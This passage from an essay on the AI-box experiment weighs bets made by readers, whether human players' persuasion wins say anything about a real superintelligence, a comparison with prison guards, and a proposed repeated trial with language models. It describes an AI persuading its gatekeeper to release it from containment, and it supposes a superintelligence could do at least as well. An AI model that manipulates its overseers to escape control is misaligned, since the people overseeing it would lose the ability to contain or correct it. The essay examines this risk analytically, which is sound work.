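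The players are also unusual. Most of the known gatekeepers were already interested in superhuman AI, and many belonged to a community that prides itself on following arguments wherever they lead. One participant wondered whether they released the AI because they were "too capable of taking arguments seriously". A stubborn guard with no interest in philosophy might be harder to persuade.

Two readers of Datawitch's account were so sure they would win as gatekeepers that each offered to bet $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of winning should expect to make money. One of the readers predicted that nobody would accept. If nobody did, that would suggest AI players doubt their chances against a gatekeeper with a lot to lose, though some might refuse because they couldn't afford to lose $1,000.

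### From the game to a real box

If even one of the reported wins is honest, words can persuade someone who has firmly resolved to keep the AI in the box, at least within the game. The winner was human, so the tactic that worked didn't need superhuman skill under those rules. A superintelligence that knew as much about its gatekeeper should be able to do at least as well.

The same tactic might not open a real box. One of Datawitch's readers objected that a gatekeeper who lets Ra out knows he isn't releasing a hostile superintelligence. Datawitch replied that a real gatekeeper's job would also be much harder, because he would have to hold out day after day against a far cleverer opponent that could escape in other ways. These differences work in opposite directions, and Datawitch admitted that they don't exactly balance. The games can't show which matters more, because none of them involves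 a superintelligence or anything like the real stakes.

Another reader suggested looking at prisons instead. Prisoners talk to guards every day and many would like to leave, but they almost never persuade a guard to open the door. A prison guard has colleagues to support him and would face serious trouble for helping an escape, as a real gatekeeper presumably would. This suggests that people can rarely persuade a guard with that much to lose. It is less reassuring about an AI that is much better than any prisoner at persuading people.

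A human played the AI in all of these games, so they don't directly show how a language model would do. A trial with a language model could repeat the game hundreds of times under the same rules, with gatekeepers chosen at random and an independent team reading every transcript. That would give a success rate and make collusion much harder. But the experimenters might not be able to keep the rule that frees the AI player from all ethical limits, because the games can distress players. After winning, pinkgothic was shaking, and Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure SoundLogic was all right as he had spent playing against him.
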